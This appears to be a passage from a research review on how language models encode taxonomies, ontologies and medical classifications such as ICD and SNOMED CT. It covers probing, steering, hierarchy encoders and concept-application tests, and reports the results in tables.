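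The counts of men and women illustrate this second point. In GPTKB v1.5, "female" is a more frequent value than "male" (196,000 triples against 168,000), although men greatly outnumber women in Wikidata. But GPTKB v1.5 gives a gender for only about 22% of people. Ghosh and colleagues think the model's output includes gender mainly where it is relevant to why someone is known. In the first GPTKB, "female" was also more frequent, but a count based on first names found more men. GPTKB 2.0 has about twice as many men as women among those with a stated gender. These counts reflect what each model produced under a particular prompt, so they don't measure how many men and women it has information about.

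### The same question on another day

The graph also changes from run to run. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Across the 52 runs that gave about 21 triples each, they counted 79 different triples, so a typical run gave only about a quarter of them. Some of the triples differed only in wording.

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to build small graphs on three topics, repeating each ten times with the same settings. The graphs on ancient Babylon had about 1,670 entities each. On average, 33% of the entities that appeared in either of two runs appeared in both under identical names. If both graphs are the same size, about half of the entities in one also appear in the other. Counting near-identical names raised the share that matched to 58%. Entities that are not in Wikidata were the least likely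 to reappear.

The language and the model made a larger difference. The process finished reliably in English, but in Italian, German and French it was still running after 96 hours. In Italian, it kept adding variants such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, had produced 440,000 entities about Babylon when the researchers stopped it. These included Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Such a graph is therefore a sample of one model's output in response to one prompt. It is more reliable for well-known entities, and comparisons at its periphery mean little without repeated runs.

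### Asking about is-a links

Tests that start from a curated graph avoid some of these problems because every model gets the same questions. *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a test, OntoLAMA, built from four ontologies that cover general web data, diseases, food and genes. It tests subsumption, the is-a relation between classes. The model had to fill in "yes" or "no" between two statements, such as "It is a poodle" and "it is a dog".

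To avoid a fully closed-world reading, they accepted a pair as false only if no third class fell under both classes and declaring the two disjoint would cause no contradiction. This still assumes the classes are disjoint.

The large version of RoBERTa scored only 55–62% on simple links, where guessing gives 50%. After training on 32 examples of each answer, it scored 87–92%. That is too few examples to teach it thousands of links between diseases or foods, so most of the information was probably already in the model, although its answers before training did not show it. The model could also have learned to answer "yes" when the second class was a general one, since only the true pairs always put the more general class second. Word2vec vectors with a simple classifier reached only 66–73% on these links, even with 128 examples of each answer, which suggests that this shortcut alone does not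 explain RoBERTa's higher scores.

Prompt wording also had a large effect. On the food ontology, the untrained model's scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across different wordings. A version of RoBERTa trained on biomedical text scored 50% on diseases without examples, no better than guessing, but 95% with 32 examples of each answer. The first score alone would have been misleading about what the model had learned.

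*Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested models of the same generation on domain and range axioms. An example of a domain axiom is that only a person can be a member of a sports team. The best model named the right domain class for 15 of 30 properties, and a baseline that relied on class frequency got 13. For range, the best model got 16 of 28 and the baseline got 3. With so few properties, only the difference for range is clear.

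### From the root to the leaves

Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, asked 18 models about ten taxonomies, from eBay's product categories to Glottolog, a catalogue of languages. In the harder version, half the questions named an item's true parent category and the other half named a sibling of that parent, for example "Is a violin a type of wind instrument?" The models could also answer "I don't know", which did not count as correct.

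Accuracy was highest for shopping categories and lower for most specialist taxonomies. Within most taxonomies, accuracy also fell from the root towards the leaves. For instance, GPT-4 correctly placed Sinitic under Sino-Tibetan but made an error lower down, on the Chinese dialect Hailu and its parent, Hakka.

Some of the differences between taxonomies come from how often a model gave an answer. The table therefore also shows each model's accuracy on the questions it answered, calculated from the published scores.

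| Taxonomy | GPT-4, all questions | GPT-4, when it answered | Claude 3 Opus, all questions | Claude 3 Opus, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay (products) | 92% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Schema.org (web data) | 73% | 91% | 32% | 93% |
| ICD-10-CM (diseases) | 92% | 92% | 87% | 91% |
| GeoNames (geography) | 65% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| NCBI (organisms) | 65% | 75% | 45% | 83% |
| Glottolog (languages) | 63% | 74% | 24% | 85% |

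Claude 3 Opus scored only 24% on the language questions mainly because it declined to answer 71% of them. It was right on most of the rest, though those may have been easier. When unanswered questions are excluded, the specialist taxonomies are still harder, but by much less.

There are exceptions to the decline towards the leaves. In the NCBI taxonomy, most models did better at the lowest level, where the question is which genus a species belongs to and the species name contains the answer, as in *Verbascum chaixii*, which belongs to *Verbascum*. At the levels just above, they did little better than guessing. Similar names also help in OAE, a taxonomy of adverse medical events. Scores for the disease classification do decline towards the leaves, but overall they are higher than for most specialist taxonomies and about as high as for shopping. Sun and colleagues suggest that they are high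 because insurance billing and other everyday uses have spread the classification's terms widely.

The decline may also occur because the questions get harder at lower levels. Near the root, the wrong answer might be a different kingdom of organisms, while near the leaves it is a close relative of the right one. Someone who knew every level of the taxonomy equally well would probably find the lower levels harder too.

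GPT-4 and Claude 3 are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests newer models on a related task, comparing the taxonomies of research papers they build with those that experts drew up for published surveys. The experts' taxonomies averaged 4.86 levels, compared with 3.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.24 for GPT-5. When the models had to use fewer categories, their taxonomies became slightly shallower. So these newer models also made fewer fine distinctions than specialists do, although building a taxonomy is a different skill from recalling one.

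### Knowing a disease without knowing its code

Each concept in an ontology has an identifier, such as GO:0001822 for "kidney development" in the Gene Ontology. The name doesn't indicate the number, so a model can only give it from memory. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, asked four models for the identifiers of tens of thousands of concepts. GPT-4 did best on all four resources, with 37% correct for ICD-10, 13% for the Gene Ontology, 1.3% for the anatomy ontology Uberon and 0.7% for Wikidata.

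The models were more accurate on identifiers that appear often on the web. Bombieri and colleagues sorted the concepts into 50 groups by the number of web pages that contain both the name and the identifier. For GPT-4, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. Averaging over groups makes these correlations stronger than they would be for single concepts, but the trend is clear. It suggests that the models learned the identifiers mainly from texts that mention them, such as scientific articles, and not from the ontology files. The models' answers for frequent identifiers also varied less when the researchers changed the language of the prompt or the randomness of the output.

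A model's failure to give a concept's identifier is weak evidence that it doesn't know the concept. GPT-4 gave the right code for 37% of the ICD-10 entries, but correctly answered 92% of the yes-or-no parent questions about ICD-10-CM, the American version. The gap is smaller than it looks, since guessing would get 50% of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the codes. Still, a doctor may know what viral pneumonia is without remembering its code, and a model could recite the code but fail to apply the definition.

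Codes matter when a model has to fill in a form or a database. If the model supplies the right name, software can look up the code, which is more effective than checking a code the model has produced from memory. Of GPT-4's wrong answers for ICD-10, 30% were codes that do not exist, which a check against the official list would catch. Most of the others were real codes for a different condition, so they would pass the check.

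## Does the match hold for medical classifications?

Medicine is a demanding test because its classifications are deep and serve several purposes. Hospitals use ICD codes for both billing and statistics. The ICD's ninth revision, which US hospitals used until 2015, has about 21,000 entries on seven levels. SNOMED CT has more than 360,000 concepts and can place one under several parents. For example, diabetes mellitus is both a disorder of glucose metabolism and a disorder of the endocrine system.

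For medicine, unlike for WordNet or Wikidata, researchers also have large collections of real texts that experts have labelled with entries from the classification. These collections exist because a trained coder reads the patient's documents after nearly every hospital stay and assigns ICD codes to them.

### Seventeen chapters in eleven models

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used such labels to look for medical concepts inside language models. They took 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They labelled each summary with only its main diagnosis's ICD-9 chapter, one of 17 broad groups such as diseases of the circulatory system. They studied 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters.

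They averaged a model's hidden states over all the tokens of a note and used a sparse autoencoder to convert the average into a list of feature activations, z. The concept vector for chapter C is

v_C = W (mean of z inside C − mean of z outside C),

where W is the autoencoder's decoder matrix. Half of the notes served to build the vectors and the other half to test them.

The detection test used the single best feature for each chapter and measured its AUC, the probability that a random note from the chapter activates it more than a random note from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer, the AUC was 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe on the whole hidden state reached 0.90–0.93 in ten of the 11 models, so one feature often came close to the probe. The concept vectors also worked to some extent on questions written by patients. In the Qwen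 models, they kept 45–86% of their advantage over chance.

The concept vectors depend little on the choice of autoencoder. When the researchers trained a new autoencoder for a medical version of Qwen, its chapter vectors had an average cosine of 0.835 with the old ones. Individual features may be less stable. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained autoencoders on a small model of coded patient records, and only 21% of the features reappeared when they changed the random seed.

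### Diagnosis or vocabulary?

Notes about heart patients share many words, so a feature could detect the chapter from vocabulary alone. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other texts. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated 2.0–2.7 of the ten on average. Notes from the neighbouring chapter activated 0.3–0.6, and sentences about sport or geography activated almost none. They conclude that the features respond to a patient's clinical situation rather than to particular words.

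The test does not fully separate the two, because a bare diagnosis also lacks most of the words in a typical note. Detection was nearly as good in the earliest layers, where a model has combined little context, as we would expect if vocabulary supplied much of the signal. A classifier that only counts words would be a useful baseline.

The notes also included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so a model could often read the answer directly. Similar leaks can inflate scores on other tasks. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV from autoencoder features and got an AUC of 0.997 with the full record of the stay, but 0.836 with only the first 48 hours. The full record includes events near the end of a stay, such as orders for comfort care, that can reveal the outcome.

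### Steering a model towards a chapter

To test whether the models use the concept vectors, Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked each model to pick a note's chapter from a list lettered A to Q. They then added the correct chapter's vector to the hidden state at the last token. They chose the best layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter on the other half. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length.

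The table shows six of the 11 models. The last column is the change minus the average effect of random vectors.

| Model | Probability before | Change | Change beyond random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
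| MedGemma 27B | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

They conclude that both model families use these concepts. The evidence is fairly good for the Qwen models, where the probability rose by 0.041 to 0.078, but much weaker for Gemma. For both general-purpose 27B models, the confidence interval includes zero, and for MedGemma 4B the random vectors did slightly better than the chapter's own. For the pretrained Gemma 3 4B, most of the figure in the last column comes from random vectors lowering the probability by 0.035.

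The list of answers also wrongly gave the sense organs their own chapter, although ICD-9 combines them with the nervous system, and it left out injuries. As a result, the later chapter names appeared beside the wrong codes. "Diseases of the Circulatory System", for example, had the code range for respiratory diseases. A model that relied on the names would choose a different letter for a heart attack than one that relied on the codes, which makes the steering results harder to interpret. Detection depends less on the list because it only requires grouping the notes correctly.

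In another experiment, three models wrote a diagnosis in their own words instead of choosing from a lettered list. Steering them towards the correct chapter produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, while steering them towards a wrong chapter reduced the number of correct diagnoses. The gains are small and depended on the researchers supplying the correct chapter, so they are evidence that the vector influences the answer, not that the model has become better at diagnosis.

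As with the maps from child to parent, steering did not always work at layers where a concept was readable. In the Qwen models, chapters were about equally readable at almost every depth, but steering worked best between roughly 60% and 85% of the way through the network. In one model, steering with the same range of strengths moved the correct letter's probability by 0.283 at an effective layer but by only 0.022 at another layer where the chapter was just as readable.

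One model, II-Medical-8B, gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and was right 6.2% of the time, close to chance. Yet its hidden states separated the chapters more clearly than those of any other model, which could not be seen from its answers alone. Adding the correct chapter's vector raised the probability of the right letter from 0.062 to 0.135.

### Why chapters and not single codes?

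Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two main reasons for working with chapters. They think a model's hidden states may not distinguish concepts as fine as single codes. They also point out that coders sometimes copy codes from earlier visits or add them for billing, so the labels contain errors. Another concern was absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one.

The point about errors is a good reason to start with chapters. But the claim that single codes may be too fine is an assumption, and comparing notes from the same chapter would have tested it. The circulatory chapter includes heart attacks, strokes and varicose veins. Telling it apart from the cancer chapter is much easier than telling one kind of sinusitis from another.

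The researchers note that ICD-9 chapters also resemble hospital departments. A model could do well by recognising the style of cardiology or obstetrics notes, without having learned how the classification divides diseases.

### Finding the level where confusion disappears

Abstraction alignment, the method of Boggust and colleagues that adds up a model's output probabilities under each broader concept, can be applied at every level of a hierarchy. At each level, one calculates the entropy

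H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more options. The "abstraction match" between two levels is the entropy at the lower level minus the entropy at the higher one. A large drop means that the model was mostly confusing concepts that the hierarchy puts together.

Suppose two models each assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four diagnoses for the same patient. Model A's diagnoses are, in order, viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia, asthma and heart failure. Model B's are viral pneumonia, pulmonary tuberculosis, lung cancer and heart failure.

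| Level in ICD-9 | Model A | Entropy | Model B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.85 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.85 |
| Group of diagnoses | Pneumonia 0.7, asthma group 0.2, heart disease 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.85 |
| Chapter | Respiratory 0.9, circulatory 0.1 | 0.47 | Respiratory 0.4, infectious 0.3, cancer 0.2, circulatory 0.1 | 1.85 |

Three quarters of model A's uncertainty disappears by the chapter level, but none of model B's does, so by this measure only model A agrees with ICD-9. Model B's low score doesn't necessarily mean it made a medical error, because all four of its diagnoses can cause a cough and breathlessness.

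Merging categories cannot increase entropy, so even a random hierarchy would reduce some of the confusion. A convincing result therefore needs a comparison with shuffled groups. The method also has little confusion to measure when a model is confidently correct, as Boggust and colleagues acknowledge.

### An audit of the coders

In their medical case study, Boggust and colleagues applied the method to human coders' work rather than to a model. They used the codes assigned to 3,372 notes in MIMIC-III, an earlier database from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV, and counted how many of a note's codes fell under each ICD-9 entry instead of using probabilities. Two professional coders and two managers from national health organisations then examined the results.

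The experts expected some of the patterns, such as codes for hypertension appearing alongside codes for endocrine and metabolic diseases, which include diabetes. But "other" and "unspecified" codes, such as the one for other and unspecified anaemias, appeared together more often than the experts thought they should. Coders are supposed to ask the doctor for details when a note is vague, partly because insurers are more likely to pay for a specific diagnosis. The experts also found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a model trained on this data might do poorly in a maternity clinic.

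The problem came partly from the classification, since ICD-9 has many catch-all codes. The World Health Organization made the codes more specific in ICD-10. A model could therefore closely match the labels in MIMIC while learning coding habits that the coders' own guidelines discourage.

This kind of error affects single codes much more than chapters. A coder who writes "anaemia, unspecified" instead of naming the type has still chosen the right chapter. Testing models on single codes would require better labels, for example from several coders who independently recode the same notes.

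### Training encoders on SNOMED CT

Earlier research on SNOMED CT did work with individual concepts, but in much smaller models. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, started from an encoder with 33 million parameters, which turns a phrase into a single vector. They trained it further so that related concepts moved closer together and general concepts moved towards the centre of the space. The space was hyperbolic, which means that the available room grows exponentially towards the edge, much as the number of concepts grows towards the bottom of a tree. The score for a proposed is-a link is

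s = −[d(child, parent) + λ(‖parent‖ − ‖child‖)],

where d is the distance between the two concepts, ‖·‖ is a concept's distance from the centre, and λ is a weight. The score is high when the two are close together and the parent is nearer the centre, so it depends on the direction of the link.

The test used links that were not in the training data, with ten false links for every true one. The table shows F1 scores.

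| Encoder | Random false parents | Mostly siblings as false parents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.297 | 0.213 |
| Standard fine-tuning on SNOMED CT | 0.888 | 0.743 |
| Hierarchy training on SNOMED CT | 0.954 | 0.899 |

When the false parents were siblings, the untrained encoder scored barely better than the 0.167 that answering "yes" every time would score. But the researchers tested the untrained encoder only by measuring cosine similarity between its vectors. The low scores therefore show that this similarity is a poor guide to is-a links, but the vectors may still contain the information.

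Another of their experiments suggests that the encoder already had some of the information. Training on WordNet raised the score on the Disease Ontology from 0.389 to 0.704 when the false parents were random. WordNet has only 605 concepts under "disease" and the Disease Ontology has over 10,000, so this training can't have taught the encoder most of those diseases. It may have learned to use what was already in its vectors, or to use clues in the names, since "viral pneumonia" contains the name of its parent.

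*Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (Dilworth, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested similar encoders on phrases with no entry of their own in SNOMED CT. For "cold-induced tingling in fingers", the best answer is "paresthesia of finger", and the broader "paresthesia" is also correct. One test used 167 concepts that SNOMED CT added after 2014, with hierarchy encoders trained on the 2014 version. The scores are averages of 1/rank for the highest-ranked correct answer.

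| Encoder | Only direct parents count | Ancestors up to four steps higher also count |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose (SBERT) | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Trained on medical synonyms (SapBERT) | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Trained on the hierarchy (HiT) | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Trained on the hierarchy and logical definitions (OnT) | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Accepting broader answers hardly helped encoders not trained on the hierarchy. They tended to find concepts similar to the query, but not the general classes above it. Training on the hierarchy largely corrected this, but finding the direct parent remained hard for every encoder.

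### Between the chapter and the code

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, measured how agreement changes with the level of detail. They used BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical articles, and checked whether its vector for each ICD entry was closer to the entry's true parent than to unrelated entries. It was closer to the parent 85.1% of the time at the coarsest level but only 58.6% at the finest, and the match was weakest for the rarest codes. They explain this by treating each vector as the concept's true meaning plus noise with variance σ²/n, where n is how often the concept occurs in the training text. For rare codes, the noise would hide the small differences between neighbouring diagnoses.

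To fix this, they added the vectors of all of a code's ancestors to its own, which raised the F1 score for predicting ancestors in ICD from about 43% to 69% without any training. However, the ancestors come from the official hierarchy, so the improvement does not mean that BioBERT had learned the hierarchy.

BioBERT is far smaller and older than the models in which Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the chapters, so the decline may be less steep in those models. They didn't compare codes within a chapter, so their study doesn't show whether it is. GPT-4's high score on parent questions about ICD-10-CM does suggest that models can answer correctly about finer distinctions than researchers have shown in their hidden states. There is thus good evidence that chapters can be detected in hidden states, mixed evidence that models use them, and no evidence of a match for single codes in the larger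 models.

These studies also do not show whether large models apply the definitions behind the classes. SNOMED CT defines a disorder of the endocrine system as a disease located in an endocrine structure. A model could have a vector that separates endocrine notes from other notes without having learned that definition.

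## Where do models depart from formal definitions?

In an ontology, anything that meets a class's definition is a full member and inherits the class's properties. If an ontology defines a familiar word in an unusual way, the software follows the new definition. Researchers have tested language models on each of these points. In many of the tests, the model has the definition in its prompt or can state it correctly, so most of the failures don't come from gaps in factual knowledge, unlike the lower accuracy on the most specific classes in a taxonomy.

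### Passing a property from birds to penguins

If every bird has some property, penguins have it just as robins do, but people don't always reason this way. In 1998, Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. He suggested that people may compare categories by similarity rather than consult a stored taxonomy.

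In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) looked for the same effect in four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because the property is invented, the models can't answer from stored facts about it. The test had 2,016 pairs of a class and a member, and an equal number of pairs of a class and a non-member. Half of the non-members were similar to the class. One measure of similarity was based on experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. On this measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to "bird" than a penguin is (0.82), so relying on similarity alone would give wrong answers.

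With this measure, the models answered 79–85% of the questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68. These correlations overstate the effect of similarity, because members tend to be more similar to their class than non-members are, so even a model that used only the taxonomy would show some correlation. Comparisons within each group are better evidence, and they show that "yes" was more likely for similar items than for dissimilar ones among both members and non-members. But the average probability of "yes" mostly stayed above one half for members and below it for non-members, so membership influenced the answer more than similarity did.

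### Swapping one value inside the model

To find where this happens, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching. They assumed that the model computes an intermediate value, "B is a kind of A", on the way to its answer. The method takes a base prompt, for example about birds and robins, and a source prompt about birds and orchids. It learns a rotation R of the hidden state at one layer and token, so that a few of the rotated coordinates hold the value. It then replaces only those coordinates:

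h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source].

Here m is 1 for the selected coordinates and 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. If the coordinates hold the value, the answer about robins should change from yes to no. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

Training the rotation raises the same worry as training a probe. As a control, the rotation was also trained with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no", and the scores were always lower. The rotations were then tested only on hard pairs, meaning dissimilar members such as penguins and similar non-members such as bees. The table shows the best score for each model.

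| Model | Correct answers without intervention | Intervention, all pairs | Intervention, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

The score fell by 17 or 18 points, although it should not depend on similarity if the coordinates held only class membership. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. The drop was only 3 to 5 points with a different similarity measure, based on how words are used in text.

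The conclusion may be too strong. Across all pairs, the intervention succeeded about as often as the model answered correctly without it, which suggests that the model's errors limit the score. The models probably make most of their errors on the hard pairs, so the intervention's lower success rate there may largely repeat the finding about their answers. Comparing the drop with each model's accuracy on the hard pairs would show whether the representations contribute anything further to it.

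The questions are also worded differently from axioms. "Birds are daxable" is a general statement like "birds fly", which is true although penguins do not fly, so answering "no" for penguins is not always illogical. The statement also implies nothing about bees, so under an open-world reading the right answer for bees is "can't tell", but the test counts "no" as correct. Questions that asked about "every bird" and allowed "can't tell" as an answer would be closer to an ontology.

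Sobotka and colleagues later tested a related inference, from one entity to another in the same category, by training models on an invented taxonomy. Its categories were deliberately defined only by shared properties, so the test cannot separate the effects of taxonomy and similarity. Models generalised more strongly along the tree if they had been trained on more ordinary text beforehand. When the researchers then trained the models on a second taxonomy that regrouped the same names, the models gradually lost the first and learned the second less well than models that had never seen the first. In an ontology, by contrast, an editor can move an entity to another class without the old grouping affecting later inferences.

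### Robins are better birds than penguins

Similarity also affects how people judge category membership. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with data from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s. The data include people's ratings of how typical each of 1,049 items is of its category, across 34 categories such as furniture and birds.

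They first grouped the models' vectors for the items into clusters and compared these with the human categories. Their measure, adjusted mutual information, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. It averaged about 0.45 for the fixed vectors at a model's input and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the newer models, as they did in the probing study by Aspillaga and colleagues.

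The measure of typicality was the cosine between the vectors for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". Most of its correlations with people's typicality ratings were below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, while most models that generate text stayed below 0.15. The layers with the best clusters had weaker correlations than the input vectors.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models learn the boundaries of categories but not their internal structure. However, cosine similarity is a crude way to look for that structure, and it was also a poor guide to is-a links in the SNOMED CT encoders. Asking the model can give a different result. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed findings from earlier research. In a 2021 study, models' scores for sentences such as "football is a sport" correlated with human ratings at 0.24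 to 0.41. In a 2024 study, ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to those of human participants, at 0.60 to 0.64. In the inheritance test, models' answers also followed a similarity measure based on human judgements. The low correlations in Shani and colleagues' work are therefore evidence about the distance between word vectors, and the models may hold information about typicality in another form.

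Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the number of bits that a grouping retains about individual items to the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its cluster. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the clustering algorithm, k-means, works by reducing this distance. People formed their categories without reference to the models' vectors, so the comparison favours the models' clusters.

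### Two different distances

A formal taxonomy does not record how typical a member is of its category. Ordinary is-a links make a penguin as much a bird as a robin, though people consider the robin more typical. A model can therefore match people's judgments well and an ontology poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose people rate robins, penguins and bats as examples of birds, giving them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. A model with these scores would agree perfectly with people, but a rule that counts anything above 0.6 as a bird would exclude penguins. A model that gave 1, 1 and 0 would match the taxonomy, but it could not predict that people asked to name a bird say "robin" more often than "penguin".

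The human categories also contain items that a taxonomy would exclude. The psychology data include bats as atypical birds and plasters as atypical clothing. A cluster that perfectly matches the human category "bird" would therefore include bats, which is an error by zoological standards.

People and models also differ on which narrower kinds they name. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and pasta, and gave eight models the same task. They counted a model's answer as valid if it appeared in a large collection of Italian web pages. On average, 67% of the models' answers were valid, and the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 82%. Some of that model's invalid answers extended a real pattern, such as turning a five-armed candelabrum into one with 13 arms. This closed-world check may reject some real objects that the web pages don't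 mention. An ontology would also allow a class of candelabra with 13 arms, even if no such candelabrum existed.

### Defining a concept without applying it

A language model can state a definition correctly and still misapply it, whereas software that stores a logical definition uses that same definition to classify things. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, generate an example under given constraints, and edit one so that it did or did not fit.

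The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly made empty places look inhabited. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking them for a definition would reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone" for a set of questions that only a person who understands the concept correctly could answer correctly. If a model answers the keystone correctly but misapplies the concept, an exam designed for people is not a valid test of that model.

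They define the potemkin rate as

P(error in using the concept | correct definition).

The error rate for classification is doubled so that 1 means no better than chance, since guessing gets half the answers right. The table shows four of the seven models and the overall figures, and also includes the undoubled error rate for classification.

| Model | Classify, published rate | Classify, actual errors | Generate | Edit |
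|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Because the published rate of 0.55 is doubled, it means that the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. Doubling is a legitimate correction for guessing, but it makes the 0.55 not comparable with the 0.40 for the other two tasks. The rates are also close to ordinary error rates, because the models defined nearly every concept correctly and the condition that they do so therefore excludes few cases.

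The post also disputes the assumption about people, who can often state a rule but fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote a poem that did not rhyme. But they did not give people the same tasks, so the size of the gap in people is unknown. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

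Some of the errors may have other causes. A model could understand each concept and still fail to satisfy all of a generation task's constraints at once. One task asks for a payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and another asks for a text that shows two psychological biases but not a third. Three psychologists labeled the biases in Reddit posts by majority vote, and experts can disagree about such cases. Each model generated only one example per concept, which gives a standard error of about nine points per model.

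Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to incoherence. They had each model generate an example or a non-example of a concept, then separately asked the same model whether the output was an example. After halving the reported scores to undo the same doubling, GPT-4o contradicted its own attempt in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in only 2%. Yet the two models made similar numbers of classification errors. Incoherence may explain many of GPT-4o's errors, but DeepSeek-R1 seems either to have consistently misunderstood some concepts or to have disagreed with the labels. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

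### Doubting correct definitions

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) reversed the task by giving newer models definitions to judge. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international standard for software engineering vocabulary, and made a false version of each. A program deleted a qualifying phrase from 2,678 of them and replaced words in the other 1,940 with related ones, for example "terms" with "relation". The researchers then asked six model set-ups whether each definition was correct. The last column is the average of the other two, and guessing would give 50%.

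| Model | Accepted correct definitions | Rejected false definitions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

Five of the six models rejected most definitions, whether correct or not. Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and found that when models rejected a correct definition, they had usually misread it or invented a fault. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was an exception. For 62% of the correct definitions it rejected, its criticism was accurate but required more precision than the standard does.

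Deleted phrases were harder to detect than replaced words. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 83% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48% of those with a missing phrase. One correct definition describes standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". When the program deleted the last four words, both models with reasoning accepted the result, and GPT-5.2 supplied the missing condition in its own explanation. This is harmless for a human reader, but in an ontology, deleting a condition widens the class, so software would admit members that the original definition excludes.

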